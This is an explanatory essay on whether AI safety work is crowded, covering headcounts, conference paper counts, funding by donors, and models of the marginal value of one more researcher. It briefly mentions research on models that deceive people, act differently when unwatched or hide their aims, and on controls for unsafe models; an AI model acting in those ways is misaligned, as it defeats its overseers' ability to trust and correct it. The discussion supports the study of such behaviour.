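# Joining AI Safety When Many Others Do: Crowding, Peer Pressure and the Value of One More Person

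## What does it mean to call AI safety crowded?

AI safety is the research, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Such harm could come from people misusing powerful models, or from models pursuing aims their makers never intended. More people apply to work in the field every year, and some people complain that it already has enough workers or that many newcomers are there because their friends are. People making either complaint call the field "crowded", but they use the word for three different situations.

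### The work and the people who do it

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* divides technical work in the field into empirical and theoretical research. Empirical researchers spend most of their time programming and experimenting on existing models. They test whether a model can deceive or manipulate people, study its internals to learn why it produces its outputs (interpretability), or design controls that would keep even an unsafe model from doing damage. Theoretical researchers prove theorems about systems that may not exist yet, looking for properties that would make an algorithm safe. Besides research, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists governance and policy, security, advocacy, grantmaking and fieldbuilding, which means bringing in and training more people.

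Some of these people work inside companies that build the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, in government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or at non-profits like Redwood Research and METR, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a drift away from universities, which cannot match the companies' computing power or the non-profits' speed. But the companies restrict what their researchers may publish.

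Much of the non-profit money comes from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Its early members focused mainly on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, but the movement also took up AI risk when most academics considered it fringe. According to Transformer, effective altruists now dominate AI safety but remain a small part of global health. Coefficient Giving, the movement's best-known funder and Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Some members think the focus on AI has gone too far. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that for the most prominent organisations, making advanced AI go well is now "functionally all that matters".

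80,000 Hours, a careers organisation founded in 2012, came out of the same movement. It offers free advice and job listings to people who want to do good through their work, and its advice now centres on AI.

People usually enter AI safety research through a fellowship, a funded training placement of some weeks or months. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs three a year. Applicants take a reasoning test, and many also take a coding assessment. Mentors then rank the people they would like to supervise. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows work full time on a research project in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Those who show promise can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. The winter 2027 programme provides a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, housing and food. *What happens after we bring people into AI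 safety*, an August 2026 essay, mentions other ways into the field, including university groups, retreats, career-transition grants and incubators for new organisations.

### Three kinds of crowd

A field can be crowded because so many people already work on the problem that one more would find little left to do. How many people that takes depends on the size of the problem, and people who discuss AI safety disagree widely about the size. Rockwell (2023) asked the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* Jackson Wagner answered that a field with enough people would look like the campaign against climate change or the US military, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law alone, and plenty of employees who do not think of their job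 as altruism.

Linch, another participant, preferred a relative measure. Suppose the world spends about $1 billion a year on preventing the very worst pandemics, and AI risk is ten times as important and tractable. Then the two problems are equally neglected once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. If AI risk is a hundred times as important and tractable, the figure is $100 billion. The two answers can be compatible, because society could be spending far too little on AI safety by Wagner's standard while someone with a talent for biology would still do more good working on pandemics. Wagner suspected that many people who say "no longer neglected" mean only that a particular person would do more good on another problem.

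"Crowded" can also mean that many people are competing for the same posts. Christians for Impact's *Counterfactual Impact* describes someone who applies to volunteer at a soup kitchen along with twenty others and gets the place more or less by chance. Had this person stayed at home, the kitchen would probably have fed the same number of people. But the town may still not have enough soup, since a kitchen with only one stove and one supervisor might have to turn away hungry people as well as volunteers.

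A field can also be crowded because its members are all doing the same thing. Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen on fields where "17 people" are "all trying to do exactly the same thing". Nielsen adds that people in a field that has grown from 50 members to 5,000 may feel more competition even when there are more resources for each of them. Feeling crowded out is therefore poor evidence about whether the problem needs more people, since a researcher can have many rivals on one topic while nobody works on a related one.

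AI safety can have too few people working on it and still have more applicants than places. 80,000 Hours' guide to technical research counts it as an advantage that the field is "highly neglected overall", but lists as a disadvantage that jobs are hard to get, which it blames on a shortage of managers. MATS calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems, yet Transformer reports that admission to MATS is nearly as competitive as admission to Harvard.

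A problem may also have many people working on it while some ways of addressing it remain neglected. Linsefors and Ace (2023) give the example of nuclear war in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction goes to preparing for the aftermath, for instance by researching foods that can be produced without sunlight. Their other example was rainforest protection, which they called a neglected part of climate work, but a commenter, jackva, replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. It is easy to assume an area is neglected when one has not looked into it.

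### The value of the last person

Someone deciding whether to join AI safety needs to know what economists call its marginal value, the good done by adding one more person. This is different from its average value, which is the total good divided by the number of people. *EA Concept*, a short explainer, illustrates marginal value with water and diamonds. Water is worth far more than diamonds in total, since everyone would die without it, but hardly anybody in a rich country would swap a diamond for one more gallon.

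The invented numbers below show a small field with diminishing returns, in which each further person adds less than the one before.

| People in the field | Total value | Average value per person | Added by the last person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 48 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 56 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 60 | 12 | 4 |

The total rises with each person in the table, so the field is better off with five people than with four. But the fifth person adds only 4 units, and anyone who judged the decision by the average of 12 would overestimate their contribution threefold. Whether the fifth person should join depends on what they would achieve elsewhere, which the table doesn't show. They should join if they would achieve 3 units elsewhere but not if they would achieve 6, even though AI safety may still be the most important problem. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking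 at the margin* gives a larger example, in which 1,000 people have produced 10 units each and the next would add 5. It likewise concludes that the problem that deserves the most resources overall need not be the best place for the next recruit.

Returns do not always diminish. The first person in a new field may get little done because they have no colleagues, and the second may then add more than the first did. The table assumes that the field is past that stage.

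Three further terms recur in these arguments.

A problem's *neglectedness* is how few people work on it, and how little money it gets, relative to its size. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* also calls this "uncrowdedness". EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces that word to Holden Karnofsky, who began rating problems by importance, tractability and uncrowdedness around 2013.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. It can be negative even when the visible result is good. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured man, but damages his spine. The paramedics would have left his spine unharmed.

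*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations raises the number of lives saved by fewer than 100, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients.

The surgeon example comes from 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), which mostly warns against making too much of it. The argument shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller, so it could still be large.

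Neglectedness describes a whole problem, whereas replaceability depends on a particular post and the next-best person who would take it. The number of people in a field therefore doesn't settle how replaceable any one of them is, though people do tend to be more replaceable in crowded fields. 80,000 Hours argues in its article on counterfactuals that in a crowded area someone else would probably have done the same work soon afterwards, and cites the thousands of existing doctors as one reason why another doctor adds less than one would think. But a country with thousands of doctors can still have a rural clinic that has advertised for two years without a reply.

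### Two separate claims

One claim to test is that growth has lowered the value of joining AI safety. A much stronger claim is that the field already has enough people. In *It's also okay for non-students to not go into AI safety*, an EA Forum discussion, the organiser of effective altruism events who started the conversation wrote that "we probably already have enough people working on AI", and admitted to leaving this out of the original post for fear of downvotes. Evidence of diminishing returns supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second. In the table, for example, the value of joining falls at every step, but the field would not do better at any step by turning the next person away.

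The other claim is that many people join because their peers do. *The career and the community* (2019) made an early version of this claim, arguing that social dynamics push new graduates towards jobs at effective altruist organisations when most of them should first build up skills and other career capital. The essay was about the whole movement, and it warned that many of its claims were unsubstantiated. In the later forum discussion, the event organiser worried about students who feel "obligated" to work on AI, and another participant offered "virtue points" to anyone who feels "peer-pressured" into one line of work and chooses another. Crowding can also embarrass people already in the field. The same participant sometimes apologises for working on AI safety when so many others already do.

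In that discussion, Thomas Kwa defended the expectation that others found oppressive. He argued that if someone wants to do the most good they can, and there are good reasons to work on AI safety, they need a better reason not to. A respondent objected that the same is true of many good things a person might do, and that no single cause should be the one people have to justify not working on. Kwa's principle can be correct and still make a nineteen-year-old who hears it at a party feel pressured.

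The two claims are independent, because one is about what the field needs and the other is about how people decide. A student might join because three housemates have, turn out to be very good at securing computer systems, and fill a post that would otherwise have stood empty. The choice would be right, even though the student could not have explained why. Someone else might spend a year on the arguments, answer every objection, join, and take a job that an equally good applicant would have done just as well. That decision would be careful, but it might add almost nothing. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes how a summer in an office shared by many of the field's organisations changed "what career choices seem reasonable to me", a change its author is mostly glad of. A changed outlook of this kind is evidence of influence, but not of whether the influence was good.

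Independent claims can still affect each other. If friends pass on a favourite research topic along with the decision to join, newcomers will concentrate on that topic, and the value of each additional person will fall faster than the headcount alone would suggest. To the extent that people join because others have, the number who have joined is weaker evidence of whether joining is a good idea.

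## How many people work on AI safety, and how fast is the number growing?

Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in his 2022 count. Two half-time workers make one FTE. The field has clearly grown fast, but it is still small compared with the AI industry. Its exact size is less certain, because a broader or narrower definition of safety work can change the count several-fold.

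### Counting people

McAleese based each estimate on a list of organisations. For the 2025 list he used an AI research tool to find them, then looked at each one's website, staff page and recent output and guessed how many people there worked on safety. The technical list had 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs. They ranged from one-person projects to the UK's AI Security Institute, which he put at 50. A second list, covering policy, governance and advocacy, had 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. The 2022 figures were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so the non-technical side grew much faster. The number of researchers using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

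Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is about 40% a year, but the curves McAleese fitted to the 2025 data rise by only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. Part of the difference comes from how he extended the curves back to 2010. He assumed that each organisation had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025, which overstates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower than it was. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Someone who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in all of it, while the curve shows about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

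The 40% figure also has problems. The 2022 list missed some organisations that already existed, which exaggerates the growth since. One reader noticed that the new data showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old data showed fewer than 50, and suspected that the current count was also too low, by 50% to 100%. McAleese thought the shortcut explained some of this. On the other hand, the 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees whom he had found by checking who posted on a research forum, and the 2025 list has no equivalent row. Extrapolating growth of 21% to 40% would give 1,300 to 1,550 people in autumn 2026 by the same method.

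A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, not everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and the list included few Chinese groups. The researcher also said the list understated CHAI's own staff, giving 10 FTEs where the researcher would have put 18. McAleese accepted the main point, described the total as a proxy for the size of the field, and said he might add a row for people outside the listed organisations.

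The list also overcounts in places. It counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. The CHAI researcher expected the list to have missed more people than it wrongly included, and the conference papers suggest the same.

### Counting papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva first used language models to identify safety research from the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers, which ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A separate project applied a similar method to papers from three of those conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 into 2026, and found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794.

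| Year | Silva, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers | Three conferences only | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | – | – | 999 | 8.3% |

The shares agree closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two projects would tend to make the same mistakes. Both used models from the same DeepSeek family and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes: safety; ethics; reliability and explanation; and everything else.

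Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The rules for borderline work affect the count a good deal. Research on making a language model robust to attack counts as safety, while the same research on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability. Interpretability counts even on toy models if it teaches something general about how models work, but explaining a decision to the person it affects counts as ethics. A first pass kept every doubtful paper and produced 3,172 candidates. A second pass removed almost a third of them because they mentioned safety only in passing, leaving 2,182. When Silva ran a different model on samples of the papers, the two models agreed 98% of the time on the first judgement and 85% on the second, so the second pass is less reliable.

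Broadening the definition changes the result far more than changing the model does. Roytburg and Miller had already classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition, which includes robustness, uncertainty and verification of any machine-learning system. Of 1,882 papers they labelled as safety, only 27% fell into Silva's safety class, while 31% fell into reliability and 32% into general machine learning. Silva chose the narrower definition because AI companies use a similar one in their own safety policies.

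By either count in the table, the number of papers has grown much faster than the number of people. Silva's total rose 38-fold in five years, roughly doubling every year. Part of that rise came from the conferences, which roughly tripled in size, from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers still rose 13-fold, far more than any of the headcounts.

Much of the rest seems to come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. The three-conference project also searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the papers without a link. Most of the new papers come from university groups and companies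 outside the organisations McAleese counted, often from people who also publish on other topics. Chatbots probably encouraged this. Once millions of people were using language models, stopping the models from giving harmful answers became an ordinary research problem that anyone with a graduate student and some computing time could work on.

Outsiders can't be the whole explanation, because papers with a link to the safety organisations also rose 30-fold, from 5 to 150. But five is a very small base, and a link may be only a grant or a fellowship, so one organisation may be linked to many authors who are not on its staff.

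Paper counts also miss some work that headcounts include. Neither project includes reports, workshop papers or blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Policy work, such as drafting an AI law, hardly shows up in paper counts. Technical governance and policy made up 1.3% of Silva's safety papers, whereas almost half of McAleese's 1,100 people were on the non-technical list.

### Money

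Funding has lately grown faster than the headcount as well. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole previous year. (Transformer's figure of $205 million since January 2024 presumably covers a narrower set of grants.)

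Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the widest survey of the other donors. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, last updated these figures on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
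| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

The sums are rough, and some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture, and Coefficient's 2026 figure alone is much larger than all funders' combined giving in 2025. Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher than the $351 million it reports itself because Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

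The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain number in the table. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of the grants. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so not all of the money will go to what most people in the field call AI safety.

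Even without the OpenAI Foundation, expected giving in 2026 is nearly three times the 2025 total, while headcount was probably growing by less than 50%. Coefficient Giving has granted Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, though McAleese estimated that Redwood had only ten people in 2025. Grants like that also pay for computing and future hiring, and funders book several years of spending at once, so the jump in funding does not imply a similar jump in staff. Still, a shortage of donations is now a less convincing reason for the field to stay small.

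The donors have changed less than the totals. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time. AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the cause. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving.

Companies and governments also pay for safety research, and most of that money is not in this table. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British research on the safety and security of AI agents computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million each through the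 AI Forge programme. None of these sums includes what AI companies pay their own safety staff, which may well be one of the largest items.

### Beside the industry

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) argued that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and that spending on them looked tiny compared with the money going into more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

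Mentat complains that the count has no definition of safety work, and that it adds about 200 people at OpenAI to a team of two or three at xAI as if the two were comparable. The 11,000 also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so safety's share of the research staff is probably higher than 3.4%.

Still, the numerator can be compared with McAleese's list, which has 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, or 85 in all. When a reader said that some of these numbers seemed low, McAleese explained that they covered teams that, judging by their publications, worked full time on safety or interpretability, and left out people who work on it some of the time. Hiring in the six months between the two counts can't explain a rise from 15 people to 200. If Olson's 373 replaced the 85, the field's total would rise from about 1,100 to about 1,400, and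 more than a quarter of those people would work at four companies.

Publications are no better as a guide to what the companies do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steeply at Anthropic, the company with the stronger reputation for caution. Readers soon questioned the Anthropic result because the company puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. All three companies also rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of published work can't show how they divide their effort. Finke had called the measurement accurate but said that what it measured was only doubtfully connected to the real question.

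The number of people making AI more capable is no easier to estimate. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the number of capabilities researchers above 100,000. McAleese thought the true figure was far lower, because most people who publish on machine learning never advance the state of the art. Dividing 1,100 safety workers by 100,000 capabilities researchers gives about 1%, but this ratio uses a strict definition of safety worker and a very loose definition of capabilities researcher. Staff numbers at individual companies are more reliable. OpenAI grew tenfold, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, while the whole safety field less than tripled over roughly the same period.

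A loose definition of who works on AI safety would have to include academics whose research helps unintentionally. One rough model started from 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI in universities, estimated what fraction of their research bears on controlling advanced systems, and treated each piece of that research as 80% less useful than dedicated safety work. The academic contribution was still about as large as the dedicated field's. The model's author had little confidence in the exact figures. A safety researcher who read it gave it perhaps a 30% chance of being roughly right, and guessed that people working directly on the problem had done about 70% of the useful work. They disagreed mainly about whether the hardest problems can be solved only by people who are trying to solve them. Todd added that most problems get similar help from neighbouring fields. Most progress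 against ageing, for example, has probably come from general biomedical research. Counting the academics would therefore make AI safety look less neglected, but not necessarily in comparison with other problems.

AI safety looks tiny on any of these counts compared with other large public problems. In the discussion of McAleese's figures, one reader cited official statistics showing 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in the United Kingdom alone in 2023. McAleese doubted that this was the right comparison, because the number of people a problem needs varies widely. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation by himself. He thought that a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. The reader agreed that this might be enough but thought it much worse to end up with too few people than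 with too many. The field would reach 3,000 people in 2028 if it grew 40% a year, and around 2031 if it grew 21% a year.

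## How much less does each new worker add as the field grows?

When the total effort on AI safety doubles, the value of adding one more worker probably falls by about half. Most estimates of the value of joining start from this rule of thumb, which follows from a model in which each doubling of effort brings the same benefit. The model is fairly good for estimating how fast the value of a newcomer falls, but much worse for estimating how high it was to begin with.

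### Equal gains from each doubling

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns tend to follow this pattern in any area with many problems of widely varying difficulty. Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten take a week each, ten take ten weeks each and ten take a hundred weeks each. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten take 10 weeks of work in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each later batch brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort.

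If the difficulties vary more smoothly, the total benefit rises with the logarithm of the effort. If N is the effort and each doubling adds a benefit of a, the total is a × log₂ N plus a constant. One more unit of effort then adds a / (N × ln 2), or about 1.44a / N, so marginal value is proportional to 1/N.

This result assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. It doesn't assume that people choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt also considered a field whose members know nothing about the problems and put equal effort into all of them at once. Returns still diminished, but more slowly. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower decline was an artefact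 of the example, in which effort concentrates on fewer and fewer problems, while real fields usually keep finding new ones.

The same curve can describe a single problem if nobody knows how hard it is. Someone might think the problem is as likely to take between 1,000 and 2,000 years of work as between 10,000 and 20,000. In that case, each doubling of effort adds the same chance of solving it.

If resources grow exponentially, logarithmic returns should produce steady progress, and some evidence from other fields fits this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher claimed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. In a companion article, Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending. Neither example is decisive. Rescher's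 claim depends on a judgment about which discoveries are first-rate, and drug development may have become harder for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

Applying the curve to AI safety also requires a figure for the gain from each doubling. A common choice is a 5% relative cut in the risk of catastrophe, which comes from a forum comment that suggested 5–10%. Nobody has measured it. At 5%, one more person removes about 0.072/N of the risk.

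| People in the field | Share of the risk removed by one more | Compared with a field of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.018% | 100% |
| 1,100 | 0.0066% | 36% |
| 2,500 | 0.0029% | 16% |

The first two rows match the field's headcounts for 2022 and 2025. At the growth rates given earlier, the field would reach the headcount in the third row between 2028 and 2030.

The middle column gives shares of the risk, not percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the person who joins a field of 1,100 lowers it to about 9.9993%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, this small reduction would save about 52,000 lives in expectation.

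The assumption that each doubling of the field removes 5% of the remaining risk is optimistic. Growing from one person to 1,100 takes about ten doublings, which at that rate would already have removed 40% of the original risk. Few people in AI safety would claim that. At 1% per doubling, the figures in the middle column would be a fifth as large, but the last column would not change. A newcomer to a field of 1,100 would still add 36% of what a newcomer to a field of 400 did.

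### People or years of work?

Headcount is a convenient measure of N but not a very good one. Research accumulates, so a newcomer in 2026 adds to what people worked out in 2016 as well as to what their colleagues are doing now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, goes further and counts all relevant work done before the world needs a solution, including work that hasn't started yet.

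A field that has grown 40% a year to reach 1,100 people has done about 3,300 worker-years of work. Five more years of the same growth would bring the total to about 17,600. If each doubling of that total removes 5% of the risk, someone who worked all five years would remove 0.002% of the risk, less than a third of the 0.0066% in the table.

Work from 2022 and work from 2028 count toward the same total, so a year of equally useful work is worth the same in either. People who joined early have no lasting advantage over later recruits except more time to work. If the field grows faster than expected, the marginal value of a year's work falls for early recruits too.

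Deciding whose work belongs in the total is harder. The rough model mentioned earlier, in which academics unintentionally contribute about as much as the dedicated field, would double N and so halve the value of a newcomer. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, gives a reason not to count the two groups together. He thinks people who focus on the catastrophic risks do whole categories of work that the wider world doesn't attempt, and that this work has "its own diminishing returns curve". If so, a thousand more papers on stopping chatbots from swearing would do little to reduce the value of studying whether models can hide their aims.

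### Taylor divides the field's effect by its members

In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a PhD student in quantum physics who was thinking of moving into AI safety, published a table estimating what such a career might achieve under different views about AI. For scenarios in which safety work could plausibly matter, Taylor gave researchers as a group a 10% chance of averting a disaster, and divided this by the expected number of people in the field. With 1,000 researchers, each would get credit for 0.01 percentage points.

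A commenter replied that this was the average value, not the marginal one, since a field of 500 people would surely have more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. Taylor had not considered this and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The user enters an estimate of how much worse a field of half the size would do, and the spreadsheet fits a curve on which each person adds a fixed percentage less than the one before.

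How much crowding matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of success, and half the field would have a 7% chance. The thousandth person then adds about 0.0038 percentage points, or 38% of the average. The last person adds less if returns follow a logarithmic curve that starts from a single researcher. Each of the ten doublings then adds one percentage point, so half the field would still have a 9% chance, and the thousandth person adds only 0.0014 points, about a seventh of the average.

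The commenter still expected the correction to be small. At a 5% cut per doubling, the thousandth person adds 0.0072 points, not far below Taylor's 0.01. But the two figures are close only because 5% per doubling implies a much more successful field than the one Taylor described, so the commenter's correction gives the newcomer a smaller share of a larger total.

Taylor also responded to the objection that a few researchers do most of the useful work, so a typical recruit would do much less than the average. Taylor argued that people who know nothing about where they would rank should expect to do an average amount, since they might be among the few, and should adjust that estimate as they learn more about their abilities. Another commenter thought people can often make a reasonable guess in advance, for example from whether they have published research or could get into a leading PhD programme.

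### A student's estimate, step by step

Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, used the logarithmic curve from the start in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem wanted a low figure that might persuade sceptical college friends, and compared a safety career with donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries.

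The model assumes that a student who graduates in 2029 will have 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and either solves the problem or ends their career. Beginners are less productive, so each of the first two years counts as 0.30 of an average researcher's year, and later years count as 0.70. The 0.30 figure comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output.

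| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted years of work | 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Share of all work in the field | 1.7 / 15,000 | 0.011% |
| Share of the risk removed, at 5% per doubling | × 0.072 | 0.0008% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | × 0.75% | 6.1 in 100 million |
| Part that would not have happened anyway | × 30% | 1.8 in 100 million |
| Lives saved in expectation | × 90 billion | about 1,650 |
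| Equivalent donation | × $4,000 | $6.6 million |

The 30% is a guess at how much of the work would go undone if the student stayed away. The 90 billion includes future generations. Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some other reason, which gives 165 billion future people. Hazem then halved this, because civilisation might recover from an AI catastrophe, and added the people alive now to get about 90 billion.

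Hazem reported $13.6 million, twice what these inputs produce. Rounding can't explain the gap, though the spreadsheet may include a step that the article leaves out. The headline figure of $5.1 million a year has the same problem, because it is the total adjusted for the chance that AI makes some donations redundant, then spread over 3.6 years. One of the sensitivity tests also looks wrong. Lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% should reduce the $5.1 million to about $3 million, but the article gives $1 million.

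A more serious error came to light in May 2026. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% risk of catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. One of its members pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%, and that even its least worried forecaster had given a figure above 0.75%. Hazem didn't know where the number had come from, and thought it had probably entered the article while a language model was looking for sources. A note at the top of the article now says that other figures may be wrong too, and that the calculation should be taken only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

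The result is proportional to the risk, so it's easy to substitute other risk estimates. The next table does this with the other inputs unchanged, and also shows the result for the 8 billion people alive today.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Whose estimate | Lives saved, future people included | Lives saved, living people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in a large tournament | 840 | 75 |
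| 0.75% | Source unknown | 1,650 | 150 |
| 3% | Domain experts in the same tournament | 6,600 | 590 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher in a survey | 11,000 | 980 |
| 25% | Samotsvety, 2022 | 55,000 | 4,900 |

The error made the career look worse than Samotsvety's real figure would have, so it doesn't undermine Hazem's case that the value is high. But the model doesn't establish a minimum value. In the least favourable cell, the career is worth about $300,000 in donations over 3.6 years, which a well-paid programmer could match. Even that cell relies on the 5% per doubling figure, the parameter Hazem said they were least confident about.

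### Where the curve fails

Cotton-Barratt expected the logarithmic rule to break down at the beginning and end of a field's life. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors, found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Returns still diminish on a square-root curve, but more slowly. A newcomer to a field of 1,100 people would add 60% as much as a newcomer to a field of 400, compared with 36% under the logarithmic rule. At 2,500 people, the figure would be 40% instead of 16%. AI safety is young enough that the square-root pattern is a serious possibility.

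Returns rise only when people make each other more productive. If ten researchers each spend a fifth of their time maintaining their own code for running experiments, an engineer who takes over that work frees up two researchers' worth of time, so the eleventh person adds more than any of the first ten. Specialisation can have a similar effect, because a field of five people is too small to have someone who only tests whether models behave differently when nothing indicates that they are being watched.

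People who make their colleagues more productive may not lose any value as the field grows. On the logarithmic curve, someone who makes everybody else 1% more productive removes 0.07% of the risk whether the field has 400 members or 2,500. That is worth as much as 4 extra researchers in the smaller field and 25 in the larger one. The 1/N rule applies to people who add only their own labour, so it understates the value of a good manager or the developer of a widely used software library.

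Returns can also rise because a task has a minimum size. The Global Priorities Project version of Cotton-Barratt's argument includes the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will certainly take 1,000 units of work. Even if the unknown part turns out to be easy, 500 units can't finish the task, so the early doublings achieve nothing on their own. Making and distributing a Covid vaccine was a similar task, because going from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have changed the chance of success. If making AI safe requires inspectors in every large data centre, the first few inspectors can't do much except persuade others to pay for the rest.

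The logarithmic argument also does not cover fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others. Each new researcher is then like another ticket in a lottery with very unequal prizes. In extreme cases, the value of the best result grows almost in proportion to the number of researchers, so the thousandth adds nearly as much as the tenth. Extra researchers help this much only if they try different approaches and there is time to find out which one worked.

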